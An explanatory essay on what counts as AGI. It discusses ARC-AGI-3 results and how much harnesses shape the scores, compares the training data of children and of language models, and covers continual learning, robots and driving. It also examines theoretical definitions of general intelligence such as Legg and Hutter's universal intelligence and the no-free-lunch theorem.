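| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | – | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

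ARC Prize's *Results* lists the last two scores for Fable and Carbon, 97.7% and 99.1%, without naming the harness. These scores presumably come from the adapter, because Faisal reports that Fable's 81.2% is the highest score in the standard harness.

Many other models still do badly on the games in ARC-AGI-3. In October a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.8% on the games, and Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.8%. The games evidently require some ability that a model can lack even if it is good at the puzzles.

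ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes replays in which the model invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and what it planned to do next. One note from a game about adjustable mechanisms reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Other models had kept similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise.

With the adapter and at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. That run scored 98.6%; the 99.9% came from a run two settings lower. The result surprised ARC Prize, which had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines because a model able to finish a game might still need much more exploration than a person. Programs that rely on brute force do need more, but the leading models tend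 either to fail to work out what a game requires or, once they have worked it out, to play about as efficiently as people.

The open competition produced high scores on much weaker hardware. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, although the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. ARC Prize reported that the same team was leading at midyear with a small open model that played by writing and running Python code. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran for nine hours on a single graphics card with no internet access. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, which does not decide the prizes.

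Frieder's system tests guesses about the rules with short series of moves, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. During a game it learns only in context and through these files. But Frieder built the system for this contest and gave it extra training on recordings of its own play, whereas the people in San Francisco had never seen such a game. So the system's score is better evidence of what a prepared system can do than of how fast a general one learns.

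### Which score is the model's own?

The dispute over harnesses began before Astra. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on a set of simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the failure to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time.

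The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 pictures. In a long game, the model would lose the record of its early experiments, which had shown what the buttons did.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps Sol's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes the older history instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

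Other software raised the score much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had Sol write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35% on the same public games, although Zeng and colleagues reran the games in which it had done badly and kept the better result for each. Sol can thus score 13%, 38% or 95% with the same weights, depending on the software used with it.

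Responding to OpenAI's results, Chollet said that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, are off limits (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). He accepts general settings that are available to every customer, as long as ARC Prize reports them and their cost, though he conceded that letting each company use different settings creates "a potential parity issue". By this standard, OpenAI's two settings are acceptable, but the method from Zeng and colleagues seems not to be, because it gives the model a strategy for playing this kind of game.

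One practical reason for the rule is that good results on familiar games may not carry over to new ones. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the others. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% in a version of one game but left it at zero in another.

ARC Prize now publishes scores from both the standard harness and the Provider Adapter, so people can choose the number they prefer. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between their scores on the standard harness, where Astra's 62.7% is still a large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

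The scores at different reasoning settings show how much the adapter matters:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness with reasoning at full strength. Constantin takes this as evidence that the surrounding software mattered more than the reasoning. The result also suggests that preserving private reasoning isn't the whole explanation, because a model with reasoning switched off should have little of it to preserve. Keeping a usable history of the game was probably important too.

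The harness can't be the whole explanation either. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same kind of memory in OpenAI's July experiment but scored only 38.3%, even though the games were easier than the private ones. The adapter also doesn't contain the rules of any game or a strategy for finding them, so Astra had to work out both.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same interface. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. The shared interface makes the standard score useful for comparing models, but the score with the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people. The people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier and didn't have to reconstruct the game from notes before each move.

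In another experiment, which departed further from the conditions of the human test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code while it played. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle fighting and to predict the guards' patrols. The human players had neither a computer to program nor scratch paper, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

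### What a game costs

Astra needed fewer moves than people but cost much more. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 per session, or about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished.

This overstates the difference, because Astra finished nearly every game and people often didn't. People finished 42% of the games in the public set. At that rate, each completed game would cost about $35 in payments, roughly a tenth of Astra's price. People would probably finish fewer of the private games, which are harder, so the true gap may be smaller.

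Most of the human payment is for people's time. ARC Prize also estimated that the electricity a brain would use costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. That figure isn't comparable with Astra's price, which also covers computer chips and staff.

In the standard harness, running Astra with no reasoning cost almost $50,000, compared with $26,000 at the maximum reasoning setting. This is presumably because a player that doesn't plan makes more moves, and the software has to send the model a new request for each one.

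### Why ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI

Astra's near-perfect score meets ARC Prize's standard for beating the benchmark, but ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. It says it warned at launch that a top score would not be proof. The games have a narrow format in which the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a winning position. Many things that people learn, such as how to manage a team, don't have such fixed rules or definite goals. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a person can acquire, and 55 small games are a tiny sample of those skills.

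Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agrees that the result is impressive but not proof. He is pleased that the model seems to build explicit symbolic descriptions of its surroundings, an approach he has advocated for years. He is mainly unsure how robust this ability is, and he expects many failures in open-ended work where nobody can easily check the answer.

It is also unclear how much practice Astra had. The paper warns that a developer could train a model on large numbers of artificial games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize doesn't say in its account of Astra whether OpenAI did this. If it did, Astra may have been less of a beginner than the people it was compared with. Such practice would probably have helped less than it did with the grid puzzles, because the private games use largely different mechanics from the public ones.

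Chollet treats the result as significant. After Astra's release, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

ARC Prize is now developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that the benchmark will test what the organizers call the "invention gap", the ability to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. They argue that AI's recent proofs of famous open problems show it can work through a problem once someone has stated it precisely. ARC Prize is also considering how to measure whether an AI system can improve itself.

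In the spring, ARC Prize wrote that AGI would be here "when a system can learn like a human", and offered its human test results as evidence that AGI had not yet arrived. By early September a machine had beaten the human baseline. The foundation is now working on a different test, which is easy to see as moving the goalposts.

The charge is only partly fair. By ARC Prize's definition, a machine that can't learn simple games that ordinary people can isn't an AGI, but learning them doesn't show that it can learn every other human skill. The paper also said in April that the gap between people and machines was a moving target and would require new versions of the benchmark. After the launch, ARC Prize gave ARC-AGI-3 a more lenient baseline and a second harness, and both changes helped machines.

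In December 2024, Chollet proposed a criterion for AGI: it will have arrived once it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC-AGI-4 could fit this criterion if ordinary people do well on its tasks. But inventing something new is hard for most people, and a test that only gifted inventors could pass would no longer show a gap between machines and ordinary human learners.

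## Should training data, lasting memory and physical skills count in the comparison?

GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people, but its developers had trained it on far more text than anyone could read. The model keeps nothing it learned once a game is over unless other software saves it. It also had no body to control. Whether machines now learn as fast as people depends on how much these differences matter.

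### A child's words and a model's text

Children hear very little language compared with what developers train a model on. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) estimates that children hear 100,000 to a million words a month, and at most about 40 million by age three. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) gives estimates of 6 to 60 million words for age five. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts the total at around 100 million by age 13, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives about 350 million for someone of college age.

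The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its largest model on 33 trillion tokens, or word fragments, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). At 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 25 trillion words, or 250,000 times what a 13-year-old has heard. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 190,000 years to finish. This amount is typical of the largest models, which use tens of trillions of words, according to Epoch AI.

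This ratio overstates the difference in learning speed, because the model also learned many things that no 13-year-old knows, including many programming languages and a lot of university physics. A fairer experiment trains a model on about as many words as a child encounters and tests it on something that children also learn.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits training text to 10 million or 100 million words. The main test checks whether a model gives a correct sentence, such as "The dogs bark", a higher probability than an incorrect one, such as "The dogs barks". Guessing would score 50%, and individual people score about 90%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model scored 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million.

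Models did much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists argue about. One model scored 65% on a set of these and did little better than guessing on how to form questions. Bazin and colleagues also point out that developers usually run the same text through a model three to ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once.

Even so, a model can learn much of English grammar from as many words as a child encounters, if its developers choose their methods well. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that an ordinary language model scored 80.5% on the same test after training on about 230 billion words, 23,000 times as many as the BabyLM model was trained on to score 81%. The ordinary model was also learning about everything else in its text, but developers evidently use far more text than grammar alone requires.

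Meaning is harder than grammar to learn from so little text. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. With more text, the models made acceptable progress on grammar but less on meaning and knowledge of the world. A child who hears the word "cup" can often see one, but the transcript includes only the words.

Models trained on a child-sized amount of data also lack the kind of fast learning that ARC-AGI-3 tests. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) concluded that the competition's data was too limited for robust in-context learning to emerge. They cite earlier evidence that the parts of a network needed for in-context learning develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Astra's ability to work out an unfamiliar game quickly therefore seems to depend on a huge amount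 of slow learning beforehand.

Children also become faster learners, but they need far less language to do so. Frank analyzed vocabulary records for 1,841 children, using a model in which the odds that a child of age *t* says a given word are proportional to *t*^κ. If children learned equally from every word they heard, κ would be 1, but the estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at 10.6, the odds rise about sevenfold between 20 and 24 months, compared with 20% if κ were 1.

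Children learn new words faster as they get older. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo. Language models that Frank trained on 24 million words of speech to children did not speed up in this way. But children's brains mature during these years, so experience may not be the only reason they learn faster.

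### Was evolution the human's training?

Joscha Bach complained to Musser about AI that has to read the entire internet. He thinks a truly intelligent system would need to read less than people do. By that standard, a machine that learned from as many words as a child does would still fall short.

The usual reply is that evolution gave people a long training too. A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, so it may be unfair to compare it with a network that starts from random numbers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, partly accepts this. He told Patel in a November 2025 podcast interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that evolution has probably helped people a lot with vision, hearing and movement. But he doubts that it explains how well they learn mathematics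 and programming, which are too recent for anyone to have evolved a special talent for them. He infers that people have a better general method of learning.

The size of the human genome supports him. It has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most two bits, so it can hold only about 750 megabytes. The training text for DeepSeek's model is roughly 100 terabytes, more than 100,000 times as much. Natural selection acted on an enormous number of animals, but each person inherits at most 750 megabytes. Evolution therefore seems closer to researchers' design of a network and its training method than to the training text. A small inheritance could still be very useful if it contains the right information.

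Another reply is that the comparison should count all the sensory data a child takes in, not only words. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly the size of a large model's training text. But much of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next, and children who are blind from birth still learn to talk and reason.

Chollet's formula avoids part of this dispute. It adds prior knowledge to experience, so a model gets the same score whether its training counts as one or the other. It also includes only information that helps with the task. Having seen descriptions of similar games lowers a model's score on a game about dipping containers in paint, but knowing about medieval Hungary doesn't.

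Bach's complaint is therefore weak for games that require almost no background knowledge, but much stronger for a subject such as tax law, where the model may already have processed thousands of pages on exactly what it is supposed to be learning.

### Where a lesson is kept

Suppose a partner at a law firm tells an AI assistant to stop using Latin phrases in contracts. With in-context learning, the correction stays in the model's input, so the assistant avoids Latin until the session ends. If the harness saves the correction as a note, it can add it to the input of every later session. Developers could also train the model further on contracts without Latin, which would change its weights so that the assistant would no longer need a reminder.

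A note works well for a rule that fits into a sentence, but less well for a skill like knowing when a client wants reassurance instead of a list of risks. A junior lawyer might pick that up by sitting in on dozens of meetings.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks that current AI lacks this second kind of learning. In a June 2025 essay, he reported spending more than 100 hours building AI tools to tidy up his transcripts and choose clips. The models often improved during a session, after he had rewritten a few of their paragraphs, but they lost what they had learned about his taste when the session ended. He compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student a written account of what went wrong. Summaries can also leave out important details. The coding tool Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement because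 its summary omitted the reason for it.

Patel wants an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. That requires continual learning, which Sutskever thinks should be central to what developers build. "A human being is not an AGI," he told Patel, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and have to learn on the job. He imagines a superintelligent 15-year-old, an eager student who knows very little and goes on to become a programmer or a doctor.

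On its first day, such a system would not meet any definition of AGI based on doing jobs. But as Patel pointed out, its copies could each learn a different job and then pool their knowledge.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), says chatbots don't learn at all once people are using them. When an interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* suggested that saved memories and in-context learning might count as learning, Sutton answered, "Their weights never change." He and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is vastly more complicated than any mind, so no amount of preparation is enough, and a system must keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

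That is a good argument for continual learning, but it doesn't show that the learning has to happen in the weights. If an assistant with a file of notes behaved just like a colleague who remembered everything, it would be odd to say it had learned nothing. Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it can accomplish, whatever the mechanism, but Hendrycks and colleagues treat searchable records as a workaround. Changing the weights can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old skills, though Sutton thinks this problem can be solved.

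### Are long inputs and notes enough?

One way to add lasting memory without changing the model's weights is to give it a longer input. DeepSeek's latest models accept a million tokens at once, which is about 770,000 words, or 85 hours of continuous speech. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, so if people talked throughout, the record would be about 12 times as long as the models accept. The software would have to summarize or search it, and Patel's objection to summaries would apply again.

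Several people who replied to Patel considered the problem less fundamental than he did. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do much the same for a model. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but were improving at both. He expected that simple further training would probably fix Patel's podcast tools. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario "AI 2027", described companies retraining a model every week, and eventually every day, on what it had done at work. The blogger Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was also less skeptical than Patel about many of these points.

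Greenblatt also suggested that AI could reach a very high level without learning as efficiently as people, partly because a company can train a model once and then copy it. That seems right as a forecast of how useful AI could be, but anyone who makes this argument can no longer claim that the machine learns as quickly as a person.

By late 2026 researchers had built several tests of whether AI agents learn from one task to the next. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists tests that use software repairs, demand forecasting and news that arrives in chronological order. It adds one in which an agent runs a series of machine-learning experiments.

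*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closest to Patel's example of an employee. More than 50 experts wrote tasks based on realistic professional work. Each task has five levels, and an agent has to pass one to unlock the next, which builds on its earlier work. Another AI system grades the work using the experts' criteria. Across 17 combinations of model and harness, revising work after feedback raised completion by a median of only 5.3 percentage points. The best system cleared 47.7% of levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks.

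Those last two figures are roughly what a system would score if it had a 75% chance of passing each level it reached. It would pass all five levels about 24% of the time (0.75⁵) and clear about 46% of all levels. So the best system may not have become any more likely to pass as it gained experience. But later levels may also be harder, in which case the system could have learned something even if its pass rate stayed steady. Professionals might not finish every task either, so the results are better evidence that the agents learn unreliably than that people learn faster.

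*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tries to isolate what saved experience contributes. It compares eleven models in the same harness as they repeatedly play unfamiliar games, and it compares memory methods on a few of the models. In the simplest condition, the model loses its record of each game before the next one starts, so any advantage another method has must come from what it saves. One method saves reusable procedures from successful games but ignores failures, which can also teach a great deal. Poor results with a method like that wouldn't show that notes can't work.

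### A teenager learning to drive

LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Sutskever gave the figure as 10 hours when he repeated the argument to Patel. Both numbers are low for a beginner who has to pass a test. People who pass the British driving test have averaged about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice. Even 67 hours is far less than self-driving cars have needed.

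At an average of 20 miles an hour, the British learner covers about 1,300 miles. By the time Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, its cars had driven some 20 million miles on public roads, about 15,000 times as far, and about 15 billion more in simulation. The ratio is too high as a measure of learning, because many of the road miles served to test the cars.

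Waymo was also aiming for a much higher standard than a teenager learning to drive. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. Waymo says that in 127 million driverless miles, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. By early 2026 it was giving about 400,000 rides a week. Teenagers reach a basic level far sooner than Waymo's cars did, but many people never drive as safely as those cars.

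The teenager's 67 hours also leave out 16 or 17 years of seeing and moving. Sutskever believes he could already recognize cars well enough to drive when he was five. He allows that evolution may explain much of this ability, so the comparison again depends on what counts as training.

Simulation also makes the machine's side of the comparison harder to assess, because engineers may do some of the learning. The interviewer for Sequoia Capital said that many of the newest self-driving companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers have to build the simulator, notice where it differs from the road and correct it.

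### Robots

Robots can sometimes learn a narrow skill quickly. In 2023 Tony Zhao and colleagues taught a pair of inexpensive robot arms to slot a battery into place and to open a small condiment cup. After about 10 minutes of demonstrations per task, the arms succeeded 80% to 90% of the time, though they learned each task separately and on a single table.

Broader skill has required much more data. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist said it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of real-world object handling, about 46 years of a person's waking life. Sutskever said the same month that training a robot in the real world to learn a new skill as quickly as a person does seemed "very out of reach". There seems to be no public evidence since then of a robot that learns new physical skills in general as fast as people do.

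People can often do such tasks by operating the same robot arms remotely, which is how Zhao's team recorded their demonstrations, so clumsy hardware isn't the whole explanation. The software also had to learn which movements to make.

### Does AGI need a body?

Physical skills don't count if AGI concerns only cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Goldfeder and colleagues object that this seems to exclude physical tasks such as locomotion. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is much easier than walking for computers, while the opposite is true for people. Excluding movement would therefore omit some of what human brains do best.

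The main argument for leaving out physical skills is that people who have been unable to move since birth can be highly intelligent. This shows that general intelligence doesn't require a working body, but not that a system could be generally intelligent if it had a working body and couldn't learn to use it. The boundary between cognitive and physical skills is also unclear in practice. Burnell and colleagues describe their framework as covering cognitive abilities, but they put motor movements in the same category as speech, text and operating a computer.

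A fairer test than walking would use a machine that neither learner was born to control, such as a small excavator with levers. Evolution would still help the person judge distances, but it would help much less with the levers.

### Which choices favor the machine?

Current systems qualify as human-speed learners only under some of these choices:

| What the comparison counts | Do the best current systems learn as fast as people? |
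|---|---|
| Moves needed to learn a short, unfamiliar game | Yes |
| All the words in earlier training | No, by a factor of tens of thousands |
| Lessons kept and built on over months of work | Nobody has shown that they do |
| New physical skills | No, apart from some narrow ones |

ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a person can acquire, so it gives no reason to exclude playing the saxophone or knowing a job after six months of doing it. By that definition, current systems still fall short on both lasting memory and physical skills. The amount of training data matters less, unless the data already covered the skill a system is supposed to be learning.

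If AGI covers only cognitive tasks and saved notes count as memory, the robots and Sutton's objection about weights are irrelevant. By that standard, the best systems learn at human speed in at least some settings that take minutes or hours, but no one has shown that they can keep up with a new employee for six months.

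## What does the word "general" require?

Whether AGI means doing tasks or learning them, a definition needs to specify how wide a range of tasks a system must handle. Some researchers take "general" to cover every problem a computer could pose. People aren't very general by that standard, which is why Yann LeCun wants to drop the word. In ordinary English, "general" requires much less. A general practitioner sees patients with many kinds of complaints but refers them elsewhere for brain surgery. If "general" means something like that in AGI, today's language models have a good claim to be general, though people can still disagree about how well a general system has to perform.

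### Every environment a computer could simulate

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without using people as the standard. They defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, and the environment is whatever responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing.

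One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

Their formula adds up an agent's success in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

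Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which can't exceed 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every environment with this reward limit that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance.

The list of environments is infinite, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones, and each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

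They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. IQ tests count 10 as the right answer, so they reward a preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. A preference for simple explanations is certain to help only if the problems an agent will face tend to have simple explanations.

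The formula sensibly gives IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a lower score than a crude program that only records which actions have worked well. Deep Blue performs brilliantly in one fairly complicated environment but fails in nearly all the others.

Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how well a person would score. Environments with very short programs contribute most of the score, and they are nothing like a kitchen or a hospital. Much of the human brain is specialized for handling information from the senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs.

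### How far the formula rewards learning

An agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, so it has to learn. In one example, it has two possible actions and earns a reward whenever it switches from one to the other. The reward in round *k* is 2⁻ᵏ, so it halves every round. An agent that earns every reward from the third round onward collects 0.25 in total, while one that starts in the eleventh round collects about 0.001. In other environments, most of the reward may come later, so a slow learner loses little.

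The formula also ignores how much computing the agent does. Wang builds limits on resources into his definition, but Legg and Hutter consider them either unnecessary or wrong. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They would even accept a machine like Ned Block's giant table of replies as intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments.

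Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable and the sum has infinitely many terms. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a practical substitute that tests agents on a large sample of randomly generated programs. This test can rank simple learning programs, but it is far from being able to show whether a machine could run a school.

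A deeper problem is that program lengths depend on the programming language, as they do in Chollet's formula, so the choice of language changes the weights. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent machines, as long as the language was simple. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a perverse choice of language can give almost any agent a score near the top or bottom of the scale. So even this definition depends on someone's choice of which problems matter most.

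### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun said on a podcast in late 2025 that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that human generality is an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, argue at more length that evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed to survive, and that people don't notice most of what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it is now fairly easy to write a program that beats him. Bats can find their way by echoes far better than people can.

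In an earlier interview excerpted in AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun also made the point by counting the possible rules that turn a set of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. Three inputs can occur in eight combinations, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. With ten inputs there are 2¹⁰²⁴, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The human optic nerve has about a million fibers, and a brain could learn only a vanishingly small share of the possible rules for a million inputs.

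The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show much about intelligence. Nearly all of these rules are as patternless as a list of coin tosses, so the only way to follow one is to store the entire list. No computer could store it either, and nobody would have any use for the result.

Hassabis replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize somewhat, but said that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In his view, human brains and large AI models are both approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealized computer, and the most versatile kind can carry out any computation. He also drew the opposite conclusion from the chess example, saying it was amazing that people had invented chess at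 all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, its limited time, memory and attention let it handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines seems too weak to establish general intelligence. A home computer from the 1980s could also run any program if it had unlimited time and memory, but somebody else would have to write the program. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran wrote that one universal machine can imitate any other, but usually much more slowly. He isn't convinced that Turing would have extended the idea of universality from computation to intelligence.

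The rest of Hassabis's reply is stronger. Human evolution didn't involve calculus or flying airliners, yet many people can learn both. Carlsen's losses to computers show that people can't play chess at the highest possible level, but he still learned a game that nobody evolved to play. People can even learn to echolocate to some extent. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues, and in a 2021 study led by Liam Norman, sighted volunteers became reasonably good at it after ten weeks of training.

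LeCun is right that human abilities have limits. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether something with limits can be called general. Chollet describes human intelligence as general only "in a limited sense", which Goldfeder and colleagues consider a contradiction in terms. But people normally call something general when it isn't confined to one kind of thing. A general store, for example, doesn't have to stock everything. Hassabis's use of the word therefore seems closer to the usual one.

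### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Both sides in this dispute refer to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns programs that search for the best solution to a problem. Every such program does equally well on average over all possible problems, if each problem has equal weight. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for programs that learn from examples.

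The result for learning is easy to check in a small case. Suppose a forecaster sees whether each of three days was wet or dry and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible four-day sequences, and every three-day opening appears in two of them, one with a wet fourth day and one with a dry one. Whatever the forecaster predicts after each opening, the forecast will be right in exactly eight of the 16 sequences, so predicting "the same as yesterday" does no better than predicting "the opposite of yesterday".

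In most places, however, wet days tend to follow wet days. The forecast "the same as yesterday" assumes this, so it is usually the better one. The theorem therefore shows that no learner can succeed without assumptions, but not that a learner with good assumptions about the real world has to be narrow. People and machines don't face all possible worlds equally often.

Goldfeder and colleagues say that definitions of AGI that claim true generality "fall prey" to the theorem. This objection doesn't directly apply to universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter had already pointed out that the theorem assumes equal weights, whereas their formula gives more weight to simple environments.

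Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This would be decisive if the system had to learn every task separately, but learning one skill can help with many tasks, as learning to read helps a person with law, cookery and chess. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning one task can help with another that has a similar structure, but add that unrelated tasks can interfere with each other. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of what a specialist can achieve. A specialist may well remain the best at its own task, but a system can be general without being the best at everything.

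### Machines that can be asked anything

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) argued that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although its successors were far better. The models could discuss a huge range of topics, work in many languages and follow instructions for tasks that their developers hadn't anticipated. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged that the models also invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but they didn't think AGI had to be flawless.

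Agüera y Arcas defended the claim again in September 2026, telling Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader ability. A language model, like a chess program, trains on only one task, which is predicting the next word. But predicting the next word of a physics lecture or a detective story takes a good deal of knowledge about the world. Once a model can do this, people can ask it for an open-ended range of things.

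Language and reasoning are more separate in people than in language models. Musser notes that people who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models have no clean separation between the two.

A machine that can be asked to do anything won't necessarily succeed, so calling it general requires some minimum standard of success, even one far below an expert's. ChatGPT met a modest standard on a great many subjects in 2023, so it seems fair to have called it general in the sense the field's founders intended, though it was much less clear that it had reached a human level.

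Critics responded within weeks. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, counted the essay among many overconfident predictions, including Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. Bender and Hanna (2023), in *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an episode of their podcast, called the claim "a maze of hype and moving goalposts".

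Goertzel still had doubts three years later. He told Musser that GPT-6 Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is an odd reason to deny that it is general, since a person who could do everything Goertzel uses Astra for would easily qualify.

### Judging machines as we judge people

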